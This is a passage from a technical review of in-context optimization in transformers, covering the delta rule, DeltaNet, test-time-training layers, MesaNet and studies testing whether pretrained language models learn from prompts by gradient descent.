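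The theory of acceleration doesn't predict the gain either, because a standard transformer can use a different step size in every layer. Gai and colleagues point out that on a quadratic loss with condition number κ, gradient descent with the best fixed step size multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step, while momentum eventually multiplies it by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). For κ = 100, these factors are 0.98 and 0.82. But for a known number of steps, gradient descent with a well-chosen sequence of step sizes does at least as well in the worst case as momentum that starts from rest. The earlier example with steps of 1 and 1/3 uses such a sequence. Vladymyrov and colleagues also found momentum-like behaviour in linear transformers that had no separate velocity.

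The theoretical argument for momentum is stronger in looped transformers, where the step size is usually the same in every loop. Ren and colleagues suggest adding momentum to looped transformers but did not test it. A more direct test of the standard transformer would add momentum to a trained model without changing its weights and measure whether a specified energy falls faster. All the momentum models here were trained from scratch, and their evaluations measure prediction quality, not whether the models reduce the proposed energies. Zimin and colleagues therefore call optimization algorithms "design analogies rather than literal solvers".

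## Optimization along the sequence and optimization through depth

YuriiFormer and the other redesigned transformers pass their optimizer's state from one layer to the next, while fast-weight layers pass theirs from one token to the next.

Suppose a prompt contains 40 examples and the network has 12 layers. An optimizer that runs through depth takes 12 steps, and at the query each step can use all 40 examples. An optimizer that runs along the sequence takes 40 steps in every layer, and each step uses only the newest example. Its fast-weight matrix stays the same size as the prompt grows, whereas softmax attention has to store every earlier key and value.

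### Overlapping keys and the delta rule

Write S_t for the fast-weight matrix after token t (not for XᵀX, as in earlier sections). In this notation, the linear attention update is

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

Adding v_t k_tᵀ to S is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −v_t·(S k_t), whose gradient is −v_t k_tᵀ. This loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as S k_t grows in the direction of v_t. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, point out that the gradient stays the same however good the current lookup is. The layer therefore keeps adding to associations it already stores.

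The delta rule, the corrected update from Schlag and colleagues, uses the squared error ½‖S k_t − v_t‖² instead. With step size β_t it is

S_t = S_(t−1) − β_t (S_(t−1) k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

The layer computes β_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If the key has length 1 and β_t is 1, looking up the key immediately afterwards returns exactly v_t.

The two rules differ when keys overlap. Let k_1 = (1, 0) have the value 1 and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) have the value 2. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Linear attention stores (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), so looking up k_1 returns 2.2 instead of 1. With β = 1, the delta rule first stores (1, 0). Looking up k_2 then returns 0.6, which is 1.4 too low, so the rule adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and stores (1.84, 1.12). The table shows the two lookups if the same pairs appear repeatedly, with the least-squares fit to all the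 pairs for comparison:

| Appearances of each pair | Linear attention | Delta rule | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 and 2.6 | 1.84 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 4.4 and 5.2 | 1.30 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 6.6 and 7.8 | 1.11 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

The delta rule always fits the newest pair exactly but introduces error on the older one. Each repetition of the two pairs multiplies the remaining error by 0.36, the square of the overlap. Least squares fits both pairs exactly as soon as it has seen them.

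No rule can avoid interference altogether. Schlag and colleagues explain that at most d keys with d entries can be mutually orthogonal, so a sequence with more than d associations causes some retrieval errors. They argue for the delta rule because a full memory needs a way to replace what it stores.

Their model with this rule, DeltaNet, was slow to train because each update needed the result of the one before. Yang and colleagues removed much of this cost by writing the fast weights as a sum:

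S_t = Σ_(i≤t) u_i k_iᵀ

u_t = β_t (v_t − Σ_(i<t) u_i (k_i·k_t))

This is linear attention with corrected values u_i in place of the v_i. In the example, the corrected values are 1 and 1.4. The vectors u_i take much less memory than a separate matrix for every token, and the layer can process a block of tokens in parallel.

The faster algorithm let Yang and colleagues train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The model had lower perplexity and better downstream results than Mamba and GLA, two recurrent models that also use constant memory per token. Hybrids that combined DeltaNet with some softmax attention layers outperformed ordinary transformers, which suggests that fast weights and stored tokens complement each other.

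### Forgetting, momentum and larger inner models

The value a key should return often changes over the course of a text. Suppose the key (1, 0) first has the value 1 and later the value 3. Linear attention returns 4, the delta rule with β = 1 returns 3, and least squares returns 2 because it weights both pairs equally. If 3 is a correction, only the delta rule returns the right value.

Many recent models therefore let old associations fade:

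S_t = γ_t S_(t−1) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The forgetting factor γ_t lies between 0 and 1 and usually depends on the token. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) derive the update with this factor as a gradient step on the linear-attention loss plus a penalty of ((1 − γ_t)/2β_t)‖S‖², so forgetting is a form of weight decay. Forgetting can also be added to least squares by giving older errors less weight. If each new token halves the weight of earlier errors, the answer in the example rises from 2 to 2.33.

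This regression view covers several sequence layers that researchers developed for different reasons. They differ in the model they fit, the loss, and how far they minimize it:

| Layer | Inner model | Loss | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Matrix | −v·(S k) | One gradient step per token |
| Mamba2, GLA | Matrix | −v·(S k) plus a penalty on size | One gradient step per token |
| DeltaNet | Matrix | Squared error | One gradient step per token |
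| Test-time-training layer | Matrix or small MLP | Usually squared error | One gradient step per batch of tokens |
| Titans | Small MLP | Squared error | Batched steps with momentum |
| Mesa-layer | Matrix | Squared error on all tokens so far, plus a penalty | Exact minimum |

Sun and colleagues introduced the test-time-training layer, whose hidden state is a small model f. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step on the error ‖f(k) − v‖², with the key k as the input and the value v as the target, and then outputs f(q) for the query q. If f is an MLP, it can store associations that no single matrix can represent. Batching computes the gradients for several tokens at the same weights, which uses hardware better but makes some gradients slightly out of date. Titans, by Behrouz and colleagues, adds momentum to the gradient steps.

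The designer of a test-time training layer chooses both the inner model and the loss. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that the method reduces to linear attention when the inner model is a single linear layer trained with the inner-product loss. Test-time training therefore includes both layers that correct their errors and layers that only accumulate.

### Do test-time-training layers learn?

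The usual account is that these layers memorize associations between keys and values and then retrieve them. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this account on two existing designs. They tested LaCT, which uses an inner MLP with momentum, on language and on predicting views of a scene from new angles, and ViTTT on image classification.

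If the layers work by memorizing, fitting the associations better should help. Liu and colleagues gave trained models extra inner gradient steps at test time. The inner loss fell, but performance got worse. They then trained new models from scratch with gradient *ascent*, which makes the inner loss rise, and in another experiment used the key in place of the query:

| Model | Language perplexity (lower is better) | New views, PSNR (higher is better) | Image accuracy |
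|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change did much harm. Liu and colleagues explain this by proving that any such layer can be written as linear attention if its inner model ends in a linear layer without a bias. Each token adds the product of an effective key and an effective value. The effective key is the inner model's hidden representation of k, and the effective value is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the inner model's output, times the step size. Gradient ascent only flips the sign of the effective values, and the rest of the network can learn to flip it back.

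The ascent experiment is strong evidence against the memorization account for LaCT and ViTTT. But both use an inner-product loss, which never measures an error in the first place, so the result probably doesn't extend to the delta rule. Gradient ascent on squared error would give

S_t = S_(t−1)(I + β_t k_t k_tᵀ) − β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Reversing the sign of v_t corrects the last term but not the first, which now amplifies what the matrix already returns for that key. When β = 1 and the key has length 1, every repetition doubles the error.

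The rewriting as linear attention also shows less than the paper's title implies. DeltaNet has the same form, with the corrected values u_i, but these contain the prediction errors that make DeltaNet a learner. An effective value that depends on every input the layer has processed so far is much more powerful than the value in ordinary linear attention.

The experiment with extra steps is weaker evidence, for a different reason. The rest of the network was trained with a fixed number of inner steps, so changing that number changes the input to later layers. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to this mismatch. Training new models with more steps would be a fairer test of whether a better fit helps.

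Liu and colleagues also simplified LaCT one component at a time. Updating only the last layer of the inner MLP lowered perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93, the best result in the series. The inner model then amounts to linear regression on fixed, learned features. After several more simplifications, removing momentum lowered perplexity from 16.12 to 15.97. The last remaining component was a Muon-type rescaling of each update. Removing it left plain linear attention and raised perplexity to 16.80. Such rescaling thus appears to help along the sequence, but Gai and colleagues found that it made transformers worse when applied between layers.

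The full method thus beats plain linear attention by only 0.37 in perplexity, while the best simplified version beats it by 0.87. Liu and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for Titans, whose inner model meets the theorem's conditions, but they have not tested this.

### What is left for training to discover

DeltaNet contains an optimizer by design, so the strongest of the four claims about an algorithm, that the network implements it, holds for this layer. Training still sets the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and therefore which regression problem each head solves, how quickly it learns and what it forgets. Training also determines how later layers use the result, and LaCT shows that they may not use it as the designers intended.

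An ordinary transformer has no such regression problem built in. It would have to assemble the pairs of inputs and targets from the sequence itself and then solve for the weights. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues looked for both stages in models trained only to predict the next token.

The sequences follow the rule s_(t+1) = W s_t plus noise. Each observation s_t has 10 entries in the main experiments, and W is a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves vector lengths. Every sequence has a new W, so the model must infer it from the observations. The regression data are pairs of consecutive observations, and the earlier probing results showed that the first layer assembles these pairs.

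Once a token contains both an input and its target, one layer of causal linear attention can take a gradient step at every position at once. The layer accumulates the sum of targets times inputs along the sequence, exactly as fast weights do. Stacking these steps is less effective because the causal mask biases the repeated updates. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore propose using depth to correct the query while leaving the fast weights unchanged.

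### Correcting the query

Write the inputs as keys k_i and the targets as values v_i. Let G be the sum of all v_i k_iᵀ, and let A be the sum of all k_i k_iᵀ plus λI. The ridge regression prediction for a query q is

G A⁻¹ q

Linear attention computes Gq. It would give the ridge prediction if the query were A⁻¹q instead of q, and a network can approach this corrected query x by starting at x = q and repeating

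x ← x + α(q − Ax)

The product Ax requires the sum of k_i (k_i·x) over all i, which is linear attention with the keys also used as values. One layer can therefore perform one iteration. After enough iterations, a single gradient step from zero weights gives the ridge prediction.

In the example with two keys, linear attention stored (2.2, 1.6) and returned 2.2 for k_1 instead of 1. With λ = 0, the corrected version of the query (1, 0) is (1, −0.75). Its dot product is 1 with k_1 and 0 with k_2, so it no longer picks up the value stored under k_2. The lookup becomes 2.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 1, although the stored matrix hasn't changed. With α = 1, the iteration approaches this answer gradually, giving 2.2, 0.64, 1.43 and 0.87.

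This construction combines the two directions of optimization. The matrix G accumulates along the sequence, while the correction of the query proceeds through depth.

### Evidence from the trained models

Von Oswald and colleagues first gave linear attention models ready-made pairs of observations. A single trained layer matched one gradient step almost exactly, in both its weights and its loss, once they also fitted the starting weights of the regression. (Zheng and colleagues' theorem supports this for suitable starting vectors, though not in general.)

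In a six-layer model, the trained weights consisted largely of blocks close to multiples of the identity. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200, and averaging this description with the original weights hardly changed the loss. This is good evidence that the model runs a simple algorithm. But the resulting formula was too convoluted for them to match exactly to their construction, so the weights alone don't identify the algorithm.

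The experiments used probes, which are linear decoders, trained separately for each layer and position. One set predicted the next observation, to measure progress on the regression, and another predicted the corrected query A⁻¹s_t. Both became more accurate with depth and context length. The same pattern appeared in standard transformers with softmax attention, MLPs and normalization.

The construction requires linear attention, so softmax is a possible obstacle. To test how much the softmax mattered, von Oswald and colleagues replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. With enough input dimensions, replacing any layer after the first made little difference to the loss. Replacing the first layer made more difference, as one would expect if that layer copies a particular token.

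This result also counts against the rival explanation that the trained networks use induction heads, which find earlier tokens resembling the current one and predict what followed them. Induction heads rely on the softmax to concentrate on the best match, so a linear layer would be a poor substitute. Such matching also becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, whereas least squares is barely affected. On these tasks, the trained networks seem to share the copying step with induction heads but not the matching step.

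The predictions of transformers with three and seven layers improved with context almost exactly as those of three and seven steps of the construction did. As in the GD++ comparison, von Oswald and colleagues tuned the construction only to predict well. In harder tasks, they had to give it features, either several past observations joined together when the observations revealed only part of the state, or the nonlinear functions that generated the data when the dynamics were nonlinear. The transformers had to learn the features themselves, so the match in these tasks covers only the regression stage.

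The most useful control used the same W for every sequence, so a model could store W in its weights instead of inferring it from the context. One layer of linear attention did far better than a gradient step, the weights had less structure, and the probes for the corrected query barely improved with depth. Since the probes can fail, their success in the main experiments is evidence of in-context optimization. The control also shows that training finds an in-context optimizer when the task requires one, not whenever the architecture allows it. Text mixes the two cases, because grammar stays the same from one document to the next while names and topics change.

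In a further experiment, von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary regression prompts of the form x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on. A model that pairs every token with its successor will correctly pair x_1 with y_1 but also wrongly pair y_1 with x_2. Least squares on the same mixture of right and wrong pairs produced an error curve similar to the models', including a brief rise before the error fell. Few other explanations of the models' behaviour would predict this early rise. Adding a trained separator token between the examples considerably improved the models' predictions.

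The evidence that these transformers assemble a regression problem is strong, but the evidence for how they solve it is weaker. Newton–Schulz would also make A⁻¹s_t easier to decode with depth, since its estimate M_k approaches A⁻¹. Distinguishing the two methods would require a swap like those described earlier, which these experiments don't include. For instance, one could replace the partly corrected query with one from another sequence and check whether the later layers' results match the iteration.

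### The mesa-layer and MesaNet

If several attention layers together approximate least squares, a single layer designed for the purpose could replace them. The mesa-layer is such a layer, and it outputs GA⁻¹q directly. Von Oswald and colleagues combined one softmax layer, which can copy tokens, with one mesa-layer. This two-layer model outperformed every other model they tested on the synthetic tasks. Deeper softmax transformers came closer to its performance, as expected if they approximate the same solution.

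Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small language models on the Pile, a large collection of English text, with softmax attention in the first layer and either linear attention or mesa-layers in the rest. The models with mesa-layers always did better than those with linear attention. They essentially matched pure softmax models when both had two layers, but did worse with four layers and MLPs. Von Oswald and colleagues call these results "not sufficient to make claims" about standard transformers, though they think mesa-optimization is possible there.

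The original mesa-layer updated A⁻¹ after every token. This made training slow, and forgetting made the calculation numerically unstable. MesaNet instead maintains running versions of G and A, both with forgetting, and solves Ax = q for each query by conjugate gradient, usually in 30 steps. Most of each step is a linear attention operation, so existing fast software can process many tokens in parallel. In effect, the layer runs internally the iterations that an ordinary transformer would have to spread across its layers. With two-dimensional keys, as in the example, conjugate gradient reaches (1, −0.75) in only two steps.

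In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues compared sequence layers inside otherwise identical language models with a billion parameters, which they trained on 50 billion tokens. MesaNet had lower perplexity than the existing recurrent models and matched the transformer on average. Accuracy on three groups of tasks was:

| Model | Reasoning that needs long context | Recall from the prompt | Unscrambling words from 100 examples |
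|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 44.3% | 39.6% | 7.3% |
| DeltaNet | 43.9% | 40.5% | 7.9% |
| DeltaNet with forgetting | 44.8% | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| MesaNet | 45.0% | 41.8% | 10.1% |
| Transformer | 45.5% | 52.3% | 7.0% |

The comparison with GLA is the most informative because a mesa-layer with zero solver steps is the same as GLA. Solving the regression problem properly improves all three scores by 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points. Each model was trained with its own layer from the start, so the comparison avoids the mismatch in Liu and colleagues' test with extra steps. The result suggests that a better inner fit can help when the loss measures real errors.

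The gap in recall is much larger than any of these gains. MesaNet finds the best possible matrix for the associations it has seen, but a matrix of fixed size can't hold everything in a long prompt, whereas the transformer keeps every key and value. MesaNet also predicts tokens better than the transformer early in a sequence and worse later on, which average perplexity doesn't show. Average perplexity is a poor guide to memory too, since a transformer that could attend to only the last 1,024 tokens had lower perplexity than most of the recurrent models.

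The trained MesaNets also partly show what training discovers when the optimizer is built in. Only a few heads get a long-term regression problem that is hard to solve, while a few solver steps are enough in many others. The condition number of A stays low in some heads and grows with the length of the text in others, typically one or two per layer. The heads with growing condition numbers often forget very little, and they need the most solver steps. Letting each head stop once its error was small enough reduced the average from 30 steps to about 9 without loss of performance.

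## Evidence from pretrained language models

The networks that most clearly optimize in context either have a built-in optimizer, like MesaNet, or were trained on sequences that each pose a new regression problem. Ordinary language models are trained on text, which rarely has that form, yet they can still learn from examples in a prompt. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that these models also learn from prompts by gradient descent, in effect fine-tuning themselves. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on examples of a particular task.

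### Attention as a weight update

The proposal starts from a single linear layer with initial weights W_0. Each gradient descent step on an example adds an error signal e_i times the input x_i, so after training the layer's output for a new input q is

(W_0 + Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ)q = W_0 q + Σ_i e_i (x_i·q)

The last sum is linear attention, with the old inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues use the identity in reverse. They drop the softmax from an attention head and separate the demonstration tokens x_i from the rest of the prompt. The head's output for a query vector q is then

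W_zero q + Σ_i (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)ᵀq = (W_zero + ΔW)q

W_zero is the matrix the head would apply without demonstrations. The demonstrations have the same effect as a weight update ΔW. Dai and colleagues call the values W_V x_i "meta-gradients".

This is the fast-weight identity again, and it holds for any linear attention head, including one with random weights. In the trained linear layer, e_i comes from differentiating a loss, whereas W_V x_i in the attention head is just the output of the value matrix, with no error computed. The identity therefore can't show that a model learns by gradient descent, so support for that claim has to come from the experiments.

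### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in two GPT-type models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They made fine-tuning as similar to prompting as they could. It changed only the key and value matrices, and it used the same examples (at most 32) in the same order and format, with one gradient step per example. They then compared the two methods in four ways:

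| What they compared | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Direction in which each method changed the attention output (cosine) | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Attention weights within the query text (cosine) | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
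| Ranking of the training tokens by attention (rank correlation) | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

The figures in the first row are high partly because prompting was much more accurate overall than fine-tuning. In the smaller model, prompting raised average accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning raised it by about 9. On SST2, a set of film reviews, prompting got 92.7% of all answers right and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected, so the overlap was no greater than prompting's overall accuracy would predict. On average, the overlap was greater than that, since prompting got 85.6% of the corrected answers right, compared with 75.5% of all answers. The large difference in accuracy is also evidence that the two methods are not the same.

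Dai and colleagues also added momentum to attention, as a running average of earlier values. In a model with 350 million parameters, perplexity fell from 15.14 to 15.02 and average accuracy with demonstrations rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They note that the running average makes the model favour recent tokens, which is known to help language models, so the gain is weak evidence that attention performs gradient descent.

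### Random vectors and untrained models

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues found a flaw in the comparison of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length 1 before subtracting the output without demonstrations, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Suppose the original output is z, with length 1, and that prompting adds a random vector r while fine-tuning adds another random vector s. Let r and s both have length √3 and be at right angles to z and to each other. The new outputs z + r and z + s then have length 2. After scaling, the two measured changes are

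(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2

(z + s)/2 − z = (s − z)/2

Both contain −z, so their cosine similarity is 0.25 even though r and s have nothing in common. That similarity is higher than either average in the table. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model without the scaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues also revised the comparison of attention weights to use each set's change from the original weights, since two sets can be similar simply because neither has moved far from the original.

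Their most important addition was a control with untrained models. These can't learn from prompts, so any similarity they show must come from the architecture or the measure. The averages over the five datasets for which they report this control are:

| Model | Changes in attention output | Changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalization trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
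| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The similarity in attention outputs is therefore not evidence of anything the model learned. Deutch and colleagues conclude much the same about the results as a whole, but that conclusion is a little too strong for attention weights, where the trained model scores higher on average than the untrained one. Most of the difference comes from one dataset, SST5, on which the trained model scored 0.31 and the untrained model 0.05.

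### Gradients from higher layers

Fine-tuning also needs information that a forward pass doesn't have in time. Take a network with two layers that computes b·a·x from an input x, with the loss ½(bax − y)². The gradient for the first layer's weight a is

(bax − y)·b·x

In a two-layer network, the gradient for the first layer's weight depends on the second layer's weight and the error of the final prediction. But in a forward pass, the first layer finishes before the second layer's output or the error has been computed. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction layer causality, meaning that a prompt's effect on a layer can depend only on the layers below it.

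To see how much this matters, Deutch and colleagues designed a form of gradient descent that respects it. They pass each layer's output through the model's final readout, measure the error in predicting the next token, and update that layer alone. Averaged over all six datasets, similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. These scores are still low. The new method also makes much larger updates than ordinary fine-tuning, and they could not rule out that the larger updates caused the improvement.

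Layer causality is a serious objection to the idea that a model fine-tunes *itself* during a forward pass, but not to the constructions for linear regression, in which the layers fit a small implicit model whose gradient has a simple formula. Deutch and colleagues point out that "gradient descent" refers to different things in the two cases. They also cite a construction in which a transformer trains a smaller transformer inside its forward pass, but know of no indication that real models do this.

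### Weights trained on text

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) criticize both versions in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They argue that most of the evidence shows only that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent, not that training on text produces such weights. The regression models are trained on exactly the kind of prompt used to test them, whereas language models are not. In a post on the Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, the author similarly complains of having expected the work on regression to explain how GPT learns from a few examples.

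Shen and colleagues also looked for signs of von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built solution in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In a model of LLaMA's size, that solution would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to zero, and about 75% of those in the value matrix. Shen and colleagues counted LLaMA's near-zero entries and found far fewer.

This is weak evidence against gradient descent, because only the products of the matrices need to be sparse. Even the products would look dense if the model stored inputs and labels along directions that don't line up with single coordinates. They also observed that the weights of the language model GPT-J kept changing during a period of training in which its ability to learn from prompts stayed about the same. This is weak evidence too, because many different weights can carry out the same algorithm.

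### The order of the examples

The main theoretical argument by Shen and colleagues concerns the order of the demonstrations. It has four steps:

1. Suppose prompting is equivalent to some learning algorithm. The prompted model must then give the same output as a model that the algorithm has trained on the same examples, for every set of examples and every query.
2. If one reorders the examples, both outputs must therefore change by the same amount.
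3. Batch gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples before each step, so the order makes no difference to it.
4. The order does make a difference to prompted language models, so prompting is not batch gradient descent.

The argument is valid, and it also applies to an implicit model inside the network. But it rules out only an exact match with an algorithm that ignores order, and a causal mask already makes such a match unlikely. For example, a prompt might contain the points (1, 2) and (2, 2), which no line through the origin fits exactly, followed by the query 3. With the step size from the earlier example, two steps of batch gradient descent predict 2.7 in either order. Two layers of the hand-built gradient head with a causal mask predict 2.82 if (1, 2) comes first and 2.94 if (2, 2) comes first. A network can have exactly the weights that the gradient descent theory specifies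 and still make predictions that depend on the order of the points.

Sequential gradient descent, which takes one step per example, also depends on the order of the examples. Deutch and colleagues point out that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the models in their comparison this way, so the argument doesn't apply there. Shen and colleagues did test sequential variants. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news articles labeled by topic, in ten different orders, and measured how much the output probabilities varied. Prompting was considerably more sensitive to the order than stochastic gradient descent or Adam.

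This is better evidence than the theorem, but the result for gradient descent depends on the step size. In the example with two points, one pass of sequential gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 predicts 1.56 or 1.68, depending on the order of the points. With a step size of 0.2, it predicts 2.64 or 3.12, a difference four times as large. An implicit optimizer would have its own step size, which might differ from the one that works well for fine-tuning.

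### Fine-tuning LLaMA on its own demonstrations

Shen and colleagues then compared prompting and fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B. They used four datasets, covering news topics, film reviews and two kinds of logical inference, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations. Fine-tuning ran for 200 passes through the demonstrations at several learning rates. One version changed the whole model. Other versions changed only the value matrix of a single layer, in the middle of the network or near the top, to imitate an implicit model.

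The comparison covered accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared, and how similar those tokens' probabilities were. All three measures showed a clear gap between prompting and every version of fine-tuning. Reordering the demonstrations in a prompt changed the results much less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning.

These results show that prompting LLaMA is not interchangeable with ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples. They are much less informative about whether LLaMA runs some form of gradient descent. Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with one another, at different learning rates and stages of training, and most pairs had little overlap, so two models both trained by gradient descent would often fail the same test.

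Shen and colleagues also guessed which implicit model to use. They chose the value matrices because earlier work on regression suggested them, and they acknowledge that they could not search every subset of weights. Even an exhaustive search might miss the right model, because implicit weights need not correspond to any of the network's own matrices.

*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) tries to make gradient descent on a language model act more like prompting. There would be little need for this if the two already had the same effect.

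### Context as an exact change of weights

A more recent line of work replaces these rough similarities with an exact equation. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider the attention output that enters the MLP at the query token. Call it a without the demonstrations and a_C with them, and let W be the first matrix of the MLP. Leaving out residual connections, the demonstrations have exactly the same effect on the block's output as changing W by

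ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C. The update has rank one, which means that it is a single column times a single row. Among all the changes to W that produce the same input to the rest of the MLP, it is the smallest. With residual connections, the block also needs a change to one of its bias vectors.

For example, let W be the identity and suppose the demonstrations change the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Then ΔW is the matrix [ 0, 0 ; 2, 0 ], and W + ΔW maps (1, 0) to (1, 2). But it leaves (0, 1) unchanged, even if the demonstrations would have changed the attention output of a token that had (0, 1) without them. Each query token therefore needs its own update, whereas ordinary training produces one set of weights for all queries.

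An exact rewriting of this kind holds for every prompt and even for untrained weights, so it is not evidence of optimization. It doesn't require attention either, since it works for any layer that mixes context into the query. Dherin and colleagues themselves describe the weight update as a computation "that is never performed on the hardware".

Dherin and colleagues also write the updates as gradient descent. Adding the demonstrations one token at a time gives a sequence of weights W_0, W_1, W_2, ..., and each difference between consecutive weights is a gradient step on a linear loss. But the loss changes at every step, and they acknowledge that one can write any sequence of additive updates this way. They recover the ordinary regression loss only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, much as von Oswald and colleagues did.

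Two experiments add some evidence, and their results could have come out differently. In a transformer trained on regression prompts, the implicit updates pointed in similar directions to the updates from fine-tuning the MLP, and reduced the test error at a similar rate. The other experiment tested whether a single weight change could work for many queries. As the change was fitted to more queries, up to 100 in a one-layer model, it became steadily better at reproducing the effect of the demonstrations on new queries. A reusable weight change is much closer to what people usually mean by learning. But both experiments used models trained only on regression, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) leaves models trained on language to future work.

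Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend the equation to the gated MLPs and normalization of recent language models. In Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, they removed the prompt, changed the weights as the equation specifies, and obtained almost exactly the same output, though they had to recompute the changes for every new token. One of their prompts, a request for a Mars weather forecast from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot, contains no examples, so there is no in-context loss that the changes could be reducing. Goldwaser and colleagues also note that infinitely many different weight changes would produce the same output, so we can't tell from the one they calculate how the model arrived at that output.

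### Regression prompts in models trained on text

A more direct test is to give a language model the kind of regression problem that researchers use with specially trained transformers. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) wrote such problems as text for 12 language models, with 50 examples in each prompt. In one task, the output depended on only one of three input variables. The average absolute error over 100 problems was 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.12 for linear regression, compared with 2.26 for GPT-4 and 5.32 for random forests, a standard machine-learning method.

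The models could also fit curves. On a new function that combined a straight line with two waves, eight of the ten best methods were language models. Fitting a straight line to the raw inputs would not perform this well, so if these models run a regression algorithm, it must use richer features than the raw inputs. Vacareanu and colleagues measured only the models' answers, which many algorithms could produce.

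Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) planned a more specific comparison in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, a student project at the University of California San Diego. They intended to give regression prompts to TinyLlama, an open language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and compare its errors with those of one gradient descent step and of GD++, but their paper gives no results for TinyLlama. It does report that GPT-4o-mini and a small Gemini model could often classify new points from examples, usually more accurately when the two classes were further apart, though this is again evidence only about performance.

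*The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (2025) applies an idea from regression theory by giving language models an initial guess at the answer, which improves their performance on a semantic similarity task. Like the gains from momentum, this improvement suggests that the theory is useful for design, but it doesn't show which algorithm the original models use.

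### Hidden Markov models

The most thorough test so far, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), looks inside language models as they predict sequences generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process with a hidden state. At each step it emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the state, and then moves at random to a new state. The language model sees only the symbols and must infer the rules of each process from the prompt to predict the next symbol.

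They tested 12 language models with up to 8 billion parameters on 75 such processes, without any fine-tuning. As the sequences grew longer, the predictions generally approached the best possible ones. Dai, Gao and colleagues compared them with several known methods:

- *Linear n-gram* methods fit a linear predictor to the last n symbols, by gradient descent or by ridge regression.
- *Nonlinear n-gram* methods do the same with combinations of those symbols.
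- *Spectral* methods estimate the process from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples.
- *Baum–Welch* repeatedly re-estimates the probabilities of the hidden process.

No single method matched the language models on every process and at every sequence length. Dai, Gao and colleagues ruled out only Baum–Welch, because it did much better than the language models on short sequences.

For each method, they also trained a linear probe to read the method's current prediction or estimate from the residual stream of Qwen-3-1.7B, a 28-layer model. They then performed interchange interventions, changing the activations for one sequence so that the probe would give another sequence's value.

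A probe can be misleading on its own. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, a probe could easily read the prediction of a *bigram* model, which uses only the latest symbol, but altering that prediction had almost no effect on the output. The same intervention worked well when the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state. In another language model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the best possible estimate of the hidden state, yet even replacing the whole activation vector did not change the output as expected.

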